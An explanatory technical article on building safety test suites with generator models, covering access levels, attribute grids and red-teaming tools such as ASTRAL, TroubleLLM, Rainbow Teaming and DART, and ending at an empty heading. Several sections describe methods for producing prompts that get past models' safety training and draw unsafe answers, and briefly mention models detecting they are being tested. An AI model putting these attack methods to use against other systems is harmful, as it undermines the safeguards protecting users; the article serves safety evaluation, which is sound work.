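# Generating synthetic safety test prompts with white-box language models

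## What a test-prompt generator is and what access to its weights adds

A safety evaluation tests how a language model behaves when users ask for things that could hurt them or others. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts (the messages a user would type), collects the answers and counts the unsafe ones. For years people wrote most of these prompts by hand, but language models now write a large share of them. A model that does this is a test-prompt generator.

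A safety test that uses generated prompts has three roles. The generator writes the prompts. The target, the model under test, answers them. The judge, a person or a model, scores the answers. One model can fill two or all three roles, but this risks circularity, meaning that the result partly reflects what the models in the test have in common.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chat assistant gives unsafe medication advice. She lists twenty topics (such as missed doses, splitting tablets, painkillers with alcohol, and herbal remedies alongside prescriptions) and ten types of user (such as the parent of a toddler, an 80-year-old man with six prescriptions, and a nursing student). Topic and type of user are attributes, which are properties of a prompt that the evaluator sets. For a missed dose and the 80-year-old man, the generator might write, "Forgot my blood pressure tablet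 this morning, do I take two tonight?" If the target's answer is to take two, the judge marks it unsafe. Five prompts for each pair of attributes make a suite of 1,000. At five minutes a prompt, a person would need about 83 hours to write the suite.

### Why models write the prompts

The usual starting point is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Earlier that year, Perez and others had also used language models for red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model fail.

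One motive for generating test prompts automatically was to reduce human labour. In *AART*, a Google project, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) described red-teaming by people as slow to adapt to new products and limited by the expertise at hand, and noted that it tires testers and exposes them to toxic material. Fixed test sets also become less useful over time. Once public, they can end up in the training data of later models, or models can improve until the tests no longer measure anything of interest. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) gave both reasons for generating new tests, and reported that in a few days they conceived, refined and generated four test suites, which they ran on 16 models.

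Coverage is the share of the intended topics, styles or features that a set of prompts reaches. For AART, Radharapu and colleagues had a language model list harmful topics, text formats and regions of the world, then write prompts that combined them. Their 3,269 prompts averaged 0.41 region keywords each, against 0.016 in a set of 38,961 red-teaming prompts that people had written for Anthropic. The comparison favors AART because the keywords came from its own test scenario and the human testers had worked to other instructions, but it does show that an old test set may miss most of what a new product needs. The generated prompts also covered regions unevenly, with five regions accounting for 53.4% of all region mentions, because the instructions put regions into the prompts but left their proportions largely to the model.

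### Four levels of access to the generator

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The model uses its weights and the text so far to compute its activations, which are layers of intermediate numbers, and then uses the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Levels of access differ in how many of these steps the evaluator can see and alter.

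With free sampling, the evaluator gives the model text and collects the text it generates. The prompt she needs depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, and most then train it further into a chat model, which answers as an assistant. A chat model will follow an instruction such as "write twenty questions about missed doses from worried parents". A base model needs the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with such questions, such as the title and first posts of a pharmacy forum.

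Chat models can also write the user's side of a conversation. A chat model's input is a single text in which markers open and close each speaker's turn. *Magpie* (2024) cuts that text off right after the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues by writing what a user might say. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can set the kind of task. For a second question, the template includes the first question and its answer, then opens the user's turn again. *Magpie* used this method to collect training data rather than safety tests, but it would also work for the medication suite with a system prompt describing a pharmacy helpline. The evaluator must control the raw text, so the method doesn't work through an interface that accepts only finished messages and adds the markers itself. Base models are also getting scarcer on commercial interfaces.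 OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for two of them, davinci-002 and babbage-002.

Token probabilities let the evaluator measure a prompt as well as read it. The probability of a whole prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In logarithms, which avoid vanishingly small numbers, the product becomes a sum:

log p(x₁ … xₙ) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

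A prompt of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.001, the product of the four. If a prompt's probability is far below that of others of the same length, the generator would seldom write it unaided, and the evaluator may want to look at it. If she runs the model herself, she can also change the probabilities before sampling, for instance to block a drug name that already appears in half the suite.

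Some commercial interfaces offer part of this access. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token the model writes, plus up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. This is enough to score a prompt the model has just produced, but it doesn't give the full distribution, and it can't score prompts from elsewhere because it covers only the model's own output. Newer models may offer less, though the evidence is users' posts on OpenAI's forum, not its documentation. Some users posted an error message they got when requesting log-probabilities from reasoning models (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*), but one poster in *GPT-5.1/5.2* still got them with reasoning switched off. Companies have a reason to limit this access, because outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture,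 as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Changing activations alters the computation partway through, before any probabilities exist. In activation steering, the main technique, the evaluator adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes, to push the text towards an attribute such as an anxious tone. She normally has to run the model herself to do this. A company could in principle allow it without handing over the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

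Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights through further training. A few thousand real questions from a pharmacy helpline could teach the generator to write like the callers, without instructions describing their style. Companies have sold fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights, but OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve version. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

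Security testers sort access into black-, grey- and white-box, and Casper and colleagues apply those terms to AI. Black-box access allows only querying the model. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and fine-tuning. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) has white-box access, so outside the companies that train the models, a white-box generator is in practice an open-weight one.

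### Access to the generator and access to the target

Most writing about white-box evaluation concerns access to the target. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with a view of the model's written reasoning, and give them days rather than weeks. The outside testers Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A white-box generator suits these terms well because the evaluator can build the medication suite on her own machines, check it and correct its balance before the target becomes available, then spend the few days of access sending prompts.

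According to Casper and colleagues, white-box access to the target model permits stronger attacks, study of the mechanisms behind a bad answer, and fine-tuning that brings out dormant harmful capabilities. In one family of attacks, gradient search, the attacker uses the gradient to work out how small changes to the input would change the target's output, then alters the prompt step by step to make the unwanted answer more likely. The resulting prompt is fitted to that one target. Gradient search is a good way to find out whether any input will make a model fail, but a poor way to estimate how often the model fails ordinary users, such as someone asking about a forgotten tablet.

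Casper and colleagues also object that black-box results depend on how evaluators choose their inputs. A better generator gives the evaluator more control over that choice, but it does not remove the objection. She still has only black-box access to the target model, and she will miss any failure that no prompt in the suite provokes.

### Black-box practice: Bloom and Petri

The best-documented current tools use none of these deeper levels. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, turns a description of a behaviour into a scored test. (It is unrelated to BLOOM, an open multilingual language model from 2022.) The researcher writes a configuration file, called the seed, that specifies the behaviour, any example transcripts and the models to use, and Bloom then runs four stages.

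1. *Understanding.* A model expands the description into a fuller account of the behaviour, how it shows itself and why it matters.
2. *Ideation.* A model writes the scenarios: the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt and the setting.
3. *Rollout.* A model writes the opening message and then plays the user, and any software tools the target calls, until the target shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
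4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a further model reports on the suite as a whole. The headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Bloom's diversity setting fixes how many scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten separate scenarios, each with four altered versions. When Gupta and colleagues varied the setting, a model that did not know its value gave the suites diversity ratings that closely matched it. In the medication suite, the evaluator could use the setting to ask for ten situations instead of fifty, but not to specify which ten.

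A generator steered only by text instructions can still write effective tests. Gupta and colleagues gave ten copies of Claude models a hidden system prompt, each prescribing a different quirk such as flattery, and Bloom separated nine of the ten from the unmodified model. In the remaining case, self-promotion, the unmodified model promoted itself about as much. They acknowledge that this approach cannot guarantee some things, such as a set of tests that differ from one another by exactly one word. The tests can also reflect the generator's biases. When they had different models write political test questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model they tried.

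Petri, released two months before Bloom, has a broader scope. Its generator is an auditor model, which receives a short written brief and conducts a conversation with the target. It invents the tools and documents the target sees, reacts to the answers, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) came with 111 briefs, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased that to 181. Early auditors asked leading questions and set up plainly artificial scenes, which could help a target tell that it was being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic also found current models weak at inventing high-level test ideas but good at turning one brief into many variants.

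In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software, and integrated Bloom with Petri. The example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the scenarios and act as auditor, GPT-5 mini as the target and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. All three are commercial models, and the pipeline needs only their text output.

### What open weights cost

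An evaluator who wants access to a generator's weights usually has to accept a less capable model, which may be weaker than the target. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. The gap may be wider for evaluators without a data centre, since Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the frontier.

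How much that matters probably depends on the test. A worried parent's question about a missed dose is easy to write, so a four-month lag should make little difference. A convincing software company with its own files and half-finished projects, of the sort a Petri auditor has to invent, is harder to write.

General capability is a rough guide to how well a model generates test prompts. Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios with four different models playing the user. On one quirk, cheerfulness that grows during a conversation, the gap between the altered target and the ordinary one was about 6 points with Claude Opus 4.1 as the user and 1 point with GPT-5, although GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch's index (150.0 against 144.7). The set-up may have favoured Opus because it also wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts, and because the targets were Claude models. Even so, an evaluator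 choosing an open-weight generator would learn more from a small trial against a target with a known fault than from the model's leaderboard rank.

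## Controlling topic and style through instructions, examples and training

An evaluator controls an attribute of a test prompt if she can ask for it and then find it in the result. The finding has to come from an independent check, in which a person or a model reads the finished prompt without knowing the request and names the attribute. For the medication suite, she could ask the generator for 50 questions from an 80-year-old man with six prescriptions, shuffle them among questions from the other nine types of user, and have a pharmacist sort the pile by user. If he sorts 40 of the 50 correctly, the control rate is 0.8. In general:

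control rate for a = (prompts requested with a that the check labels a) ÷ (all prompts requested with a)

The rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose she also asks for 50 questions without specifying a user, and the pharmacist assigns 35 to the old man. The instruction has then raised the share only from 0.7 to 0.8. The pharmacist also makes mistakes. If he recognises 90% of the old man's questions and wrongly attributes 10% of everyone else's to him, an observed share of 0.8 corresponds to a true share of (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.88.

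Controlling one attribute also means keeping the others fixed. If the old man's questions drift from missed doses to memory loss, she can't tell whether the target answered badly because of who asked or what he asked. The instructions in *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) run this risk. For harmful test questions, the generator has to assume that the user is a teenager or a student, and it works from a description of an AI incident. For harmless questions, it gets a general instruction that mentions neither. The harmful questions are therefore likely to be more specific and sound younger, and a safety filter might use those differences to separate the two groups without recognising any harm.

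Generators miss the requested length, even though it should be the easiest attribute to control because a program can count words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier trained on generated prompts, reports that language models tend to write about one length band longer than the instruction asks. The developers compensated by adjusting how often they requested each band. Generated prompts may miss a requested tone, such as anxiety, by just as much, and developers won't notice unless they check.

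### Attribute grids

An attribute grid has one cell for every combination of attribute values. For each cell, software fills in an instruction template with its values and sends the instruction to the generator. The medication suite, with its 20 topics and 10 types of user, is such a grid. *SIGMA* (2026) contains a template for safety prompts, with slots for a subject area, a threat model (who might cause harm, and how) and a class, either benign or safety-critical.

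A grid fixes proportions that a general request leaves to the model, such as the regional ones that were so uneven in AART. It also lets the evaluator compare cells that differ in a single attribute. But it fixes only what is requested, and the generated prompts may differ. The template in *SIGMA* asks the generator to return each prompt in a record where the class is already filled in from the request. Anyone who computes failure rates by class from those records is therefore grouping prompts by requested class, and would need a separate check to know which class each prompt actually belongs to.

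Grids also grow quickly. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* that eight attributes with five values each give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and that testing them all at five seconds per test would take more than 20 days.

Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of prompts by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one prompt. If the evaluator adds four tones and three lengths to the medication grid, it has 20 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 cells. She can cover every pair with 200 prompts, one for each combination of topic and user, by rotating the tones and lengths through them. However, she will probably miss a failure that needs three particular values at once, such as a nursing student asking about tablet-splitting in a joking tone.

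Sorokin and colleagues search the grid instead. Their tool starts with random cells, has a generator write a prompt for each, and scores the target's answers. It then makes new cells by swapping values between the more successful ones and altering single values. Rules can exclude nonsensical combinations, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. One version also rewards prompts that lie far from the failures already found, and periodically replaces weak candidates with new ones. In more than a million tests on safety, car navigation and vehicle control, guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial sampling in nearly every configuration. The version that rewards distance found fewer failures than plain search, but of more kinds. Search is better suited to finding failures than to estimating a failure rate for each topic, because it moves away from cells where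 the target behaves well.

Sorokin and colleagues had two domain experts from outside the project review 50 of GPT-4o mini's outputs before adopting it as the generator for navigation requests. The experts rated 93.5% of them valid on average. These were requests for restaurants and car parks rather than safety prompts, but reviewing 50 prompts takes little enough work to be practical for almost any test suite.

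### ASTRAL

ASTRAL (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) is the best worked example of a grid for safety testing. It crosses 14 safety categories with six writing styles (including slang, technical language and role play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert), giving 420 cells. A test suite meets ASTRAL's coverage criterion when every cell has its set number of prompts. With three prompts per cell, a suite has 1,260.

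Their motive was that older test sets are unbalanced and out of date. In BeaverTails, a large public set of safety prompts, fentanyl came up once in 839 drug-related entries, although it is now the main cause of drug deaths. ASTRAL's generator is GPT-3.5, with three aids besides the instruction:

- *Retrieved documents.* The generator can draw on 20 stored prompts for each safety category, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. All of them had already produced unsafe answers in earlier tests on GPT-3.5.
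- *Examples in the instruction.* Three sample prompts illustrate the requested writing style, and three more the persuasion technique.
- *Web search.* The generator can look up recent news, so a prompt can refer to current events.

Ugarte and colleagues compared three versions of the tool against 1,260 prompts drawn at random from BeaverTails, 90 per category. The table gives the number of unsafe answers from each target.

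| Target | BeaverTails sample | Retrieved prompts only | With style examples | With style examples and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26 | 54 | 53 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 62 | 77 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 107 | 216 | 271 | 265 |
| Mistral | 128 | 267 | 368 | 340 |
| Llama 2 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 54 |
| Llama 3 | 59 | 72 | 56 | 71 |
| Vicuna | 240 | 282 | 275 | 315 |
| Sum | 602 | 973 | 1,121 | 1,180 |

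(Ugarte and colleagues give the last total as 1,126, which is the sum without Llama 2.)

The full tool found nearly twice as many failures as the old test set, a random sample from BeaverTails. Most of the gain came with the retrieved prompts, which had been stored because they had already made GPT-3.5 fail. The comparison shows that a generator finds more failures per prompt when it has successful examples to imitate, but it does not measure how well the generator kept to the requested category and style. Web search helped most against Llama 2, the second-oldest target, and made little difference for the three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 was one of the targets and also judged all the answers, which can make a test circular.

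The balanced grid makes styles easy to compare because each has 210 requests. In the version with style examples but no web search, role-play requests drew 153 unsafe answers from GPT-3.5 and 160 from Mistral, far more than any other style on either model, but none from Llama 2. An unbalanced set could easily have hidden these differences.

These figures apply to prompts *requested* in a style, because nobody checked whether the prompts had that style. One published example was meant to be an unsafe prompt about controversial politics, written in slang and using evidence-based persuasion. The result is a muddled question about election polls that has the slang and some statistics but asks for nothing harmful. Under the coverage criterion, it still counts as covering that combination. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how researchers used the same criterion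 to guide their prompts when testing the model before its release.

A reviewer model can catch prompts that miss their intended attribute. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a separate model compares each synthetic prompt with its intent, passes or rejects it, and gives a reason that informs the next attempt. Because this reviewer knows the intent, it may be more likely to see the attribute than a reader who doesn't. Dropping rejected prompts without replacing them also unbalances the grid, because the hardest cells lose the most prompts. The evaluator has to refill each cell until it reaches its quota and report the cells that never did.

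### Training the generator on the attributes: TroubleLLM

The effect of an instruction depends on how the generator already interprets terms such as "slang" or "discrimination". Fine-tuning on examples can bring its interpretation closer to the evaluator's. In *TroubleLLM*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM in this way. Their models are now old, but few others have trained a generator specifically to write safety prompts with chosen attributes and then tested whether the prompts have them.

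TroubleLLM writes a prompt based on one of three inputs from the evaluator: a keyword that must appear, a topic with an example sentence, or an instruction style, given as an existing prompt to imitate. The third is meant for instruction attacks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training. New attacks appear too quickly to name and collect, so the generator has to pick up the pattern from a single example.

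Xu and colleagues built the training pairs from SafetyPrompts, an existing collection sorted by topic and type of attack. For the keyword condition, software picked out the distinctive words of a prompt, and the generator learned to write that prompt when told to include those words. For a topic or an instruction style, they took two prompts from the same group, used one as the example and trained the generator to write the other. This method needs no new human labels, but it assumes that the existing labels are right and that two prompts from one group share a style.

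They also wanted prompts that mislead a target, without paying anyone to read the answers. Their method ranks prompts in four steps.

1. Collect at least three prompts written for the same condition.
2. Get an answer to each from ChatGPT, which serves as the reference for safe behaviour, and from BELLE, an open chat model.
3. Turn both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measure how similar they are.
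4. Rank the prompts, putting the one with the least similar answers first, on the theory that BELLE has probably gone wrong there.

A ranking loss then teaches the generator to prefer the misleading prompts. For a prompt q and a condition c, let l(q, c) be the average log-probability per token that the generator gives to q. The loss adds up, over all pairs in which r(i) is smaller than r(j):

max(0, l(qᵢ, c) − l(qⱼ, c))

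Here r has to measure how *dissimilar* the two answers are. Xu and colleagues define r as similarity, but the formula as printed would then reward the least misleading prompts. Suppose prompt A has dissimilarity 0.2 and prompt B has 0.6, while the generator gives A an average log-probability of −1.5 and B −2.0. The less misleading prompt is more likely, so the loss is −1.5 − (−2.0) = 0.5. Training shifts the weights until B is at least as likely as A and the loss is zero. The method needs the generator's token probabilities and weights, but only text from ChatGPT and BELLE.

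An answer may differ from ChatGPT's because it is worse or shorter rather than unsafe. Taking the least similar of several answers reduces this problem, but the ranking is still a rough proxy for harm.

A generator trained this way writes nearly the same prompt each time it gets the same condition, so Xu and colleagues added a continuation task. They cut training prompts off at random points and trained the model to finish them. At test time, the evaluator can supply different openings to get different prompts. The training objective combines the ranking loss with an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the most misleading prompt in each group, using weights that adjust during training. The whole run took eight to ten hours on one GPU.

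In the main comparison, each method produced 500 prompts on each of four topics. Diversity was measured with Self-BLEU, which scores overlap in wording within a set, so a lower score means more varied prompts. Topic match was measured by clustering the prompts' embeddings and counting how many prompts fell into the cluster for their own topic.

| Topic | Self-BLEU, TroubleLLM | Self-BLEU, ChatGPT | Topic match, TroubleLLM | Topic match, ChatGPT |
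|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.728 | 0.693 |
| Religion | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.714 | 0.673 |
| Race | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| Profession | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.642 | 0.610 |

TroubleLLM beat ChatGPT on every topic, but its margins on topic match were small, and those on instruction style were smaller still, from 0.004 to 0.027. It is unclear whether the continuation task contributed to TroubleLLM's lower Self-BLEU, because Xu and colleagues never trained a version without it. Removing the ranking loss left Self-BLEU on gender almost unchanged (0.030) but lowered the measured toxicity of ChatGPT's answers from 9.60 to 8.28. Removing the instruction condition raised Self-BLEU to 0.033.

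Three trained annotators then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a prompt contained the keyword, was related to the topic or followed the instruction style. TroubleLLM scored 0.83, 0.77 and 0.73, against 0.80, 0.73 and 0.65 for ChatGPT. The annotators looked at 30 prompts per type of attack. If that means 180 per generator, the standard error of the four-point gap on topic is about 4.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The eight-point gap on instruction style is better evidence, but not conclusive. About one TroubleLLM prompt in six apparently lacked its required keyword, which is odd because any program can check whether a word is present.

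### What a topic rating leaves unchecked

Annotators are lenient when asked whether a prompt matches a named topic. Asked about "gender discrimination", they may say yes to a prompt that only mentions a woman in passing. The question is leading because it names the topic, and it allows the same prompt to match several topics. A stricter test hides the requested topic and asks the annotator to choose from the full list. The evaluator can then tabulate requested topics against chosen ones and see, for example, that annotators read a quarter of the "painkillers with alcohol" prompts as "missed doses".

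A topic rating also doesn't measure variety within the topic. If all 50 prompts on missed doses concerned blood pressure tablets, every one would still pass. The clustering score that Xu and colleagues used can even improve as variety falls, because near-identical prompts form a tight cluster. In their study TroubleLLM also did better on Self-BLEU, which is evidence against near-identical prompts being the reason for its clustering score. But an evaluator who tunes a generator only for cluster purity may end up with 50 versions of one question.

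Copying is harder to rule out because TroubleLLM's topic condition supplies an example sentence on the topic. A prompt that only swaps one group for another in that sentence would still match the topic. Evaluators can test for this by comparing each prompt with its own example as well as with the other prompts in the set.

Replacing the annotators with a model such as ChatGPT would make the check cheaper but would not fix these problems. If the same model also wrote the prompts, it would probably accept those that match its own idea of the topic, even where that idea is mistaken. Annotators share fewer mistakes with the generator, but they cannot easily judge whether a prompt tests the intended behaviour, which often takes a specialist. In the medication suite, a question about "splitting tablets" is useful only if splitting that particular tablet is dangerous, which a pharmacist would know.

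### One cell per combination: Rainbow Teaming and its successor

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, combined a grid with a search for the most effective prompts. Their archive has ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles along the other, and each of its 100 cells holds a single prompt, the best one so far. The search repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
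2. Have a model, the mutator, rewrite the prompt for the new risk category and then for the new attack style.
3. Discard the result if it is too similar in wording to the prompt it came from.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the answer with the answer to the prompt now in that cell. The one with the more unsafe answer keeps the place.

Reusing old prompts helps because a trick that works in one category often works in another after small changes. Versions that started from scratch each time, or stayed within a single cell of the archive, did worse. After 2,000 cycles, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

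Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell in advance and use no classifier to confirm that the finished prompt belongs there. They argue that classifiers make mistakes, and that choosing the cell first stops the mutator from missing whole categories. Both points are fair, but a full archive, like ASTRAL's full grid, may still contain prompts that don't match their cells. Risk category was checked indirectly, because the safety classifier Llama Guard counted a prompt as successful only if the answer violated the category of its cell. By that measure, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%. Attack style had no such check, and since the style rewrite comes last, it could also make the risk category less clear.

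The archive is also tailored to its target model. Prompts from the Mistral archives drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B less than 1% of the time, while prompts that worked on Llama 2-chat also worked on Mistral 64% of the time.

The method also works on harmless attributes. To find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong, Samvelyan and colleagues used an archive with three dimensions: topic, question word and length. They controlled length by telling the mutator to lengthen or shorten the question. When they generated questions from scratch instead of reworking old ones, cells stayed empty, particularly those for short questions, which fits the drift towards greater length reported in *HaloGuard 1.0*.

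Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, put the missing check into training. They fine-tune four small generators, all based on GPT-2, on a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles. First, judge models label existing prompts, and the generators learn to write each prompt when asked for its labels. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a generator receives a requested category c and style s, writes a prompt x, and earns a reward that depends on the target's answer y:

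reward = average over answers of p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

The reward is the product of the judge's probability that the prompt and answer fall in the requested category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and the probability that the answer is unsafe. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. If the style probability drops to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.072. An effective prompt in the wrong style therefore gets little reward, so the generator can't ignore the request as one trained on harm alone would. Wang and colleagues report that their method filled 27.63% more grid cells than earlier training methods, and that the toxicity of the best prompt in each cell, added up over the grid, was 25.97% higher.

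The same judges supply the reward and decide which cell a prompt fills, so a generator can learn whatever surface cue makes a judge label a prompt "role play", and the coverage figure would rise even if the prompt used no role play. One of the style judges was a general model with only 3 billion parameters, because no specialised classifier for attack styles existed. Having people sort a sample of the prompts without seeing the requests, as the pharmacist did, would show how much of the gain is real. The category label also depends on the target's answer, so a cell may stay empty because the target answers safely, even if the generator wrote what the evaluator asked for.

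All these grids require the evaluator to name the attributes beforehand. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with groups that form during the search, based on how compatible the prompts' texts are. This method could find kinds of prompts that nobody thought to list, but the evaluator can't request them in advance.

### Staying close to a reference set

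Some attributes are easier to show than to name. An evaluator with 200 real questions from a pharmacy helpline may not be able to say what makes them sound real, but she can ask for prompts that stay close to them. Nöther, Singla and Radanović, in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (2025), turned this into an optimisation problem. A model T rewrites each reference prompt P so that the target's answer becomes as harmful as possible, under the condition that

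distance(P, T(P)) ≤ ε

where ε is a budget for change that the evaluator sets. The reference set then determines topic, style and type of harm, and the results show which questions are a small edit away from a bad answer.

Ordinary language models did poorly at eliciting harmful answers with prompts that stay close to a reference prompt. Because they are autoregressive, writing one token at a time, they must rewrite the whole sentence to change one word, and nothing in the process measures how far the new sentence is from the reference. Nöther and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small paraphrasing model, with a penalty for exceeding the permitted distance. It barely improved on the unmodified prompts and sometimes did worse. Against a version of GPT-2, its success rate on one reference set was 1.88%, compared with 2.27% for the unmodified prompts. Prompting a larger model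 with successful examples elicited more harmful answers, but similarity to the reference fell from 0.69 to 0.40 on Vicuna, on a scale where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

DART works on the embedding of the whole prompt. A trained model predicts a small vector to subtract from it, and separate software turns the altered embedding back into text. The vector's length directly measures the change, and training penalises any length above ε. When ε was small, DART found more harmful prompts close to the reference prompt than any of the other methods. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, confirms this description but notes that "diffusion" in DART means a learned noise model, not the repeated denoising that image generators use.

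Nöther and colleagues also ran DART on BeaverTails prompts to see where Vicuna was weakest. Small changes to the prompts often produced unsafe answers on controversial and adult topics, but seldom on self-harm, terrorism or privacy. An evaluator with a reference set sorted by topic can get this breakdown without describing any of the topics.

The finding about autoregressive generators comes from small models and from targets released in 2023 or earlier. A current model told to change no more than three words might do much better, and the evaluator could enforce the limit on any generator by sampling many variants and discarding those too far from the original prompt. Most of DART's successful prompts contain typing errors, grammatical mistakes or stray words, which matters more for ordinary test prompts than for attacks. Nöther and colleagues reasonably argue that a safe model should withstand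 such errors, but a helpline question with an unrelated word in the middle is no longer close to what a caller would write, even if its embedding is close to that of a realistic question.

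## Controlling topic and style inside the generator

Besides writing instructions, choosing training examples and selecting finished prompts, an evaluator who runs the generator herself can intervene while it writes. She can start it at a different point in the conversation, change the probabilities used to sample each token, or change the activations that produce those probabilities.

### Opening the user's turn

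The simplest intervention is to give the model only the tokens that open the user's turn and let it write the message, as in *Magpie*. This works even on models whose training objective excluded user messages. *Magpie* speculates that these models still memorise what user messages look like.

Without further guidance, a model started this way produces ordinary requests. More than half of the messages from Llama 3 70B were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful, so a suite of 1,000 such prompts would contain fewer than ten harmful requests. The method is therefore a poor source of attacks but a reasonable source of everyday questions, such as those in the medication suite.

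The system prompt sets the topic, and *Magpie* also used it to get messages in Chinese. However, the model may follow the system prompt as loosely as any other instruction. In longer conversations, the model can also start answering as the assistant instead of writing the user's next message, which happened most with the 8-billion-parameter model. A system prompt about the multi-turn setting reduced the problem.

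### Guiding each token

Adding "worried parents" to the system prompt shifts the generator's probabilities. The evaluator can measure the shift at every token and enlarge it. Before each token she runs the generator twice on the same unfinished prompt, once with the attribute in the system prompt and once without it. She then samples from

p ∝ p_u × (p_c / p_u)^w

Here p_c is a token's probability with the attribute requested, p_u is its probability without that request, and w is an adjustable weight. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The method is called classifier-free guidance and is best known from image generators.

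Suppose the generator has written "My son missed his dose and I'm", and two candidates for the next word are "worried" and "wondering". Their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20 when the attribute is requested, and 0.10 and 0.40 when it isn't. The table shows each word's share of their combined probability.

| Weight w | "worried" | "wondering" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% |
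| 3 | 98% | 2% |

At w = 0 the generator ignores the attribute, and at w = 1 it follows the instruction as it normally would. At w = 2 the unnormalised values are 0.10 × 3² = 0.9 for "worried" and 0.40 × 0.5² = 0.1 for "wondering". Each increase of 1 in w multiplies the odds of "worried" against "wondering" by six. A negative weight pushes the text away from the attribute.

Raising w makes the prompts less varied. At w = 2, nine in ten prompts that reach this point and take one of the two words will take "worried", so 50 prompts from worried parents may all express that worry in the same words. High weights can also promote tokens that hardly fit. Suppose "frantic" has probability 0.001 with the attribute and 0.00001 without. At w = 3 its unnormalised value is 10, against 2.7 for "worried", although the generator would have written it only once in a thousand times when asked for worried parents.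 A sensible precaution is to discard every token whose p_c falls below some threshold before applying the weight.

Guidance also strengthens every change the instruction causes. If asking for an 80-year-old man shifts the generator's topic from missed doses to memory loss, a weight of 2 strengthens that shift along with the age. Asking for a 40-year-old man in the second run, instead of leaving the user unspecified, helps because the ratio p_c / p_u then mostly reflects age. Either way, generation takes roughly twice the computation, and the evaluator needs the full set of probabilities from both runs, which a commercial interface that returns only five alternatives per token doesn't provide.

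### Building a steering vector

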